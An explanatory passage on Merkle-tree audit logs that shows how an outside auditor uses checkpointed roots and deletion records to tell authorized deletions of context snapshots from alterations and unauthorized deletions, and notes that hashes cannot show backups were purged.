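L*ᵢ* = H(header*ᵢ* ‖ c*ᵢ*)

The rest of the tree is the same as before, with N₁₂ and N₃₄ combining the leaves in pairs and R at the top.

1. On 1 June, the firm builds the tree and sends R to an outside auditor in a checkpoint.
2. On 1 July, a program deletes the snapshot's content and salt. It keeps header₃ and c₃, so 100 kB shrinks to perhaps 200 bytes.
3. The program adds a deletion record to the mandatory log. It names leaf 3 of this tree and version 2 of the rule that context snapshots expire after 30 days unless they are locked or on hold. The next checkpoint covers this record.
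4. In September, an auditor examines the refund. The auditor calculates L₁, L₂ and L₄ from the full records and L₃ from header₃ and c₃, and then works up to the root. The result equals R, so the three remaining records and the snapshot's header haven't changed since the checkpoint.
5. The auditor reads in header₃ that the missing content was a context snapshot from 1 June, finds the deletion record, and confirms that the rule was already in force and allowed the deletion.

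The auditor needs both the root and the deletion record, as other changes to the same tree show:

| What someone does | Does the root match? | What the deletion record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the snapshot's content after 30 days | Yes | A rule that allows it | Authorized deletion |
| Changes the amount in the tool call | No | Nothing relevant | Alteration |
| Deletes the authorization's content but keeps c₁ | Yes | No record, or a rule that doesn't cover authorizations | Unauthorized deletion |
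| Does the same and relabels the authorization as a snapshot | No | A rule that appears to allow it | Alteration |
| Deletes the snapshot during a legal hold | Yes | A rule that doesn't allow deletion during a hold | Unauthorized deletion, if the auditor knows about the hold |

Deleting the authorization leaves the root unchanged, so an auditor who checked only hashes would miss the loss of the most important record. In the last case, someone might falsely write in the deletion record that no hold applied. The firm should log each legal hold when it begins, so that a checkpoint establishes its date.

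A valid deletion record also doesn't prove that the content is gone. The firm may still have the snapshot in a backup, and no hash can rule that out. The auditor would have to examine the backups and archives to confirm the deletion.
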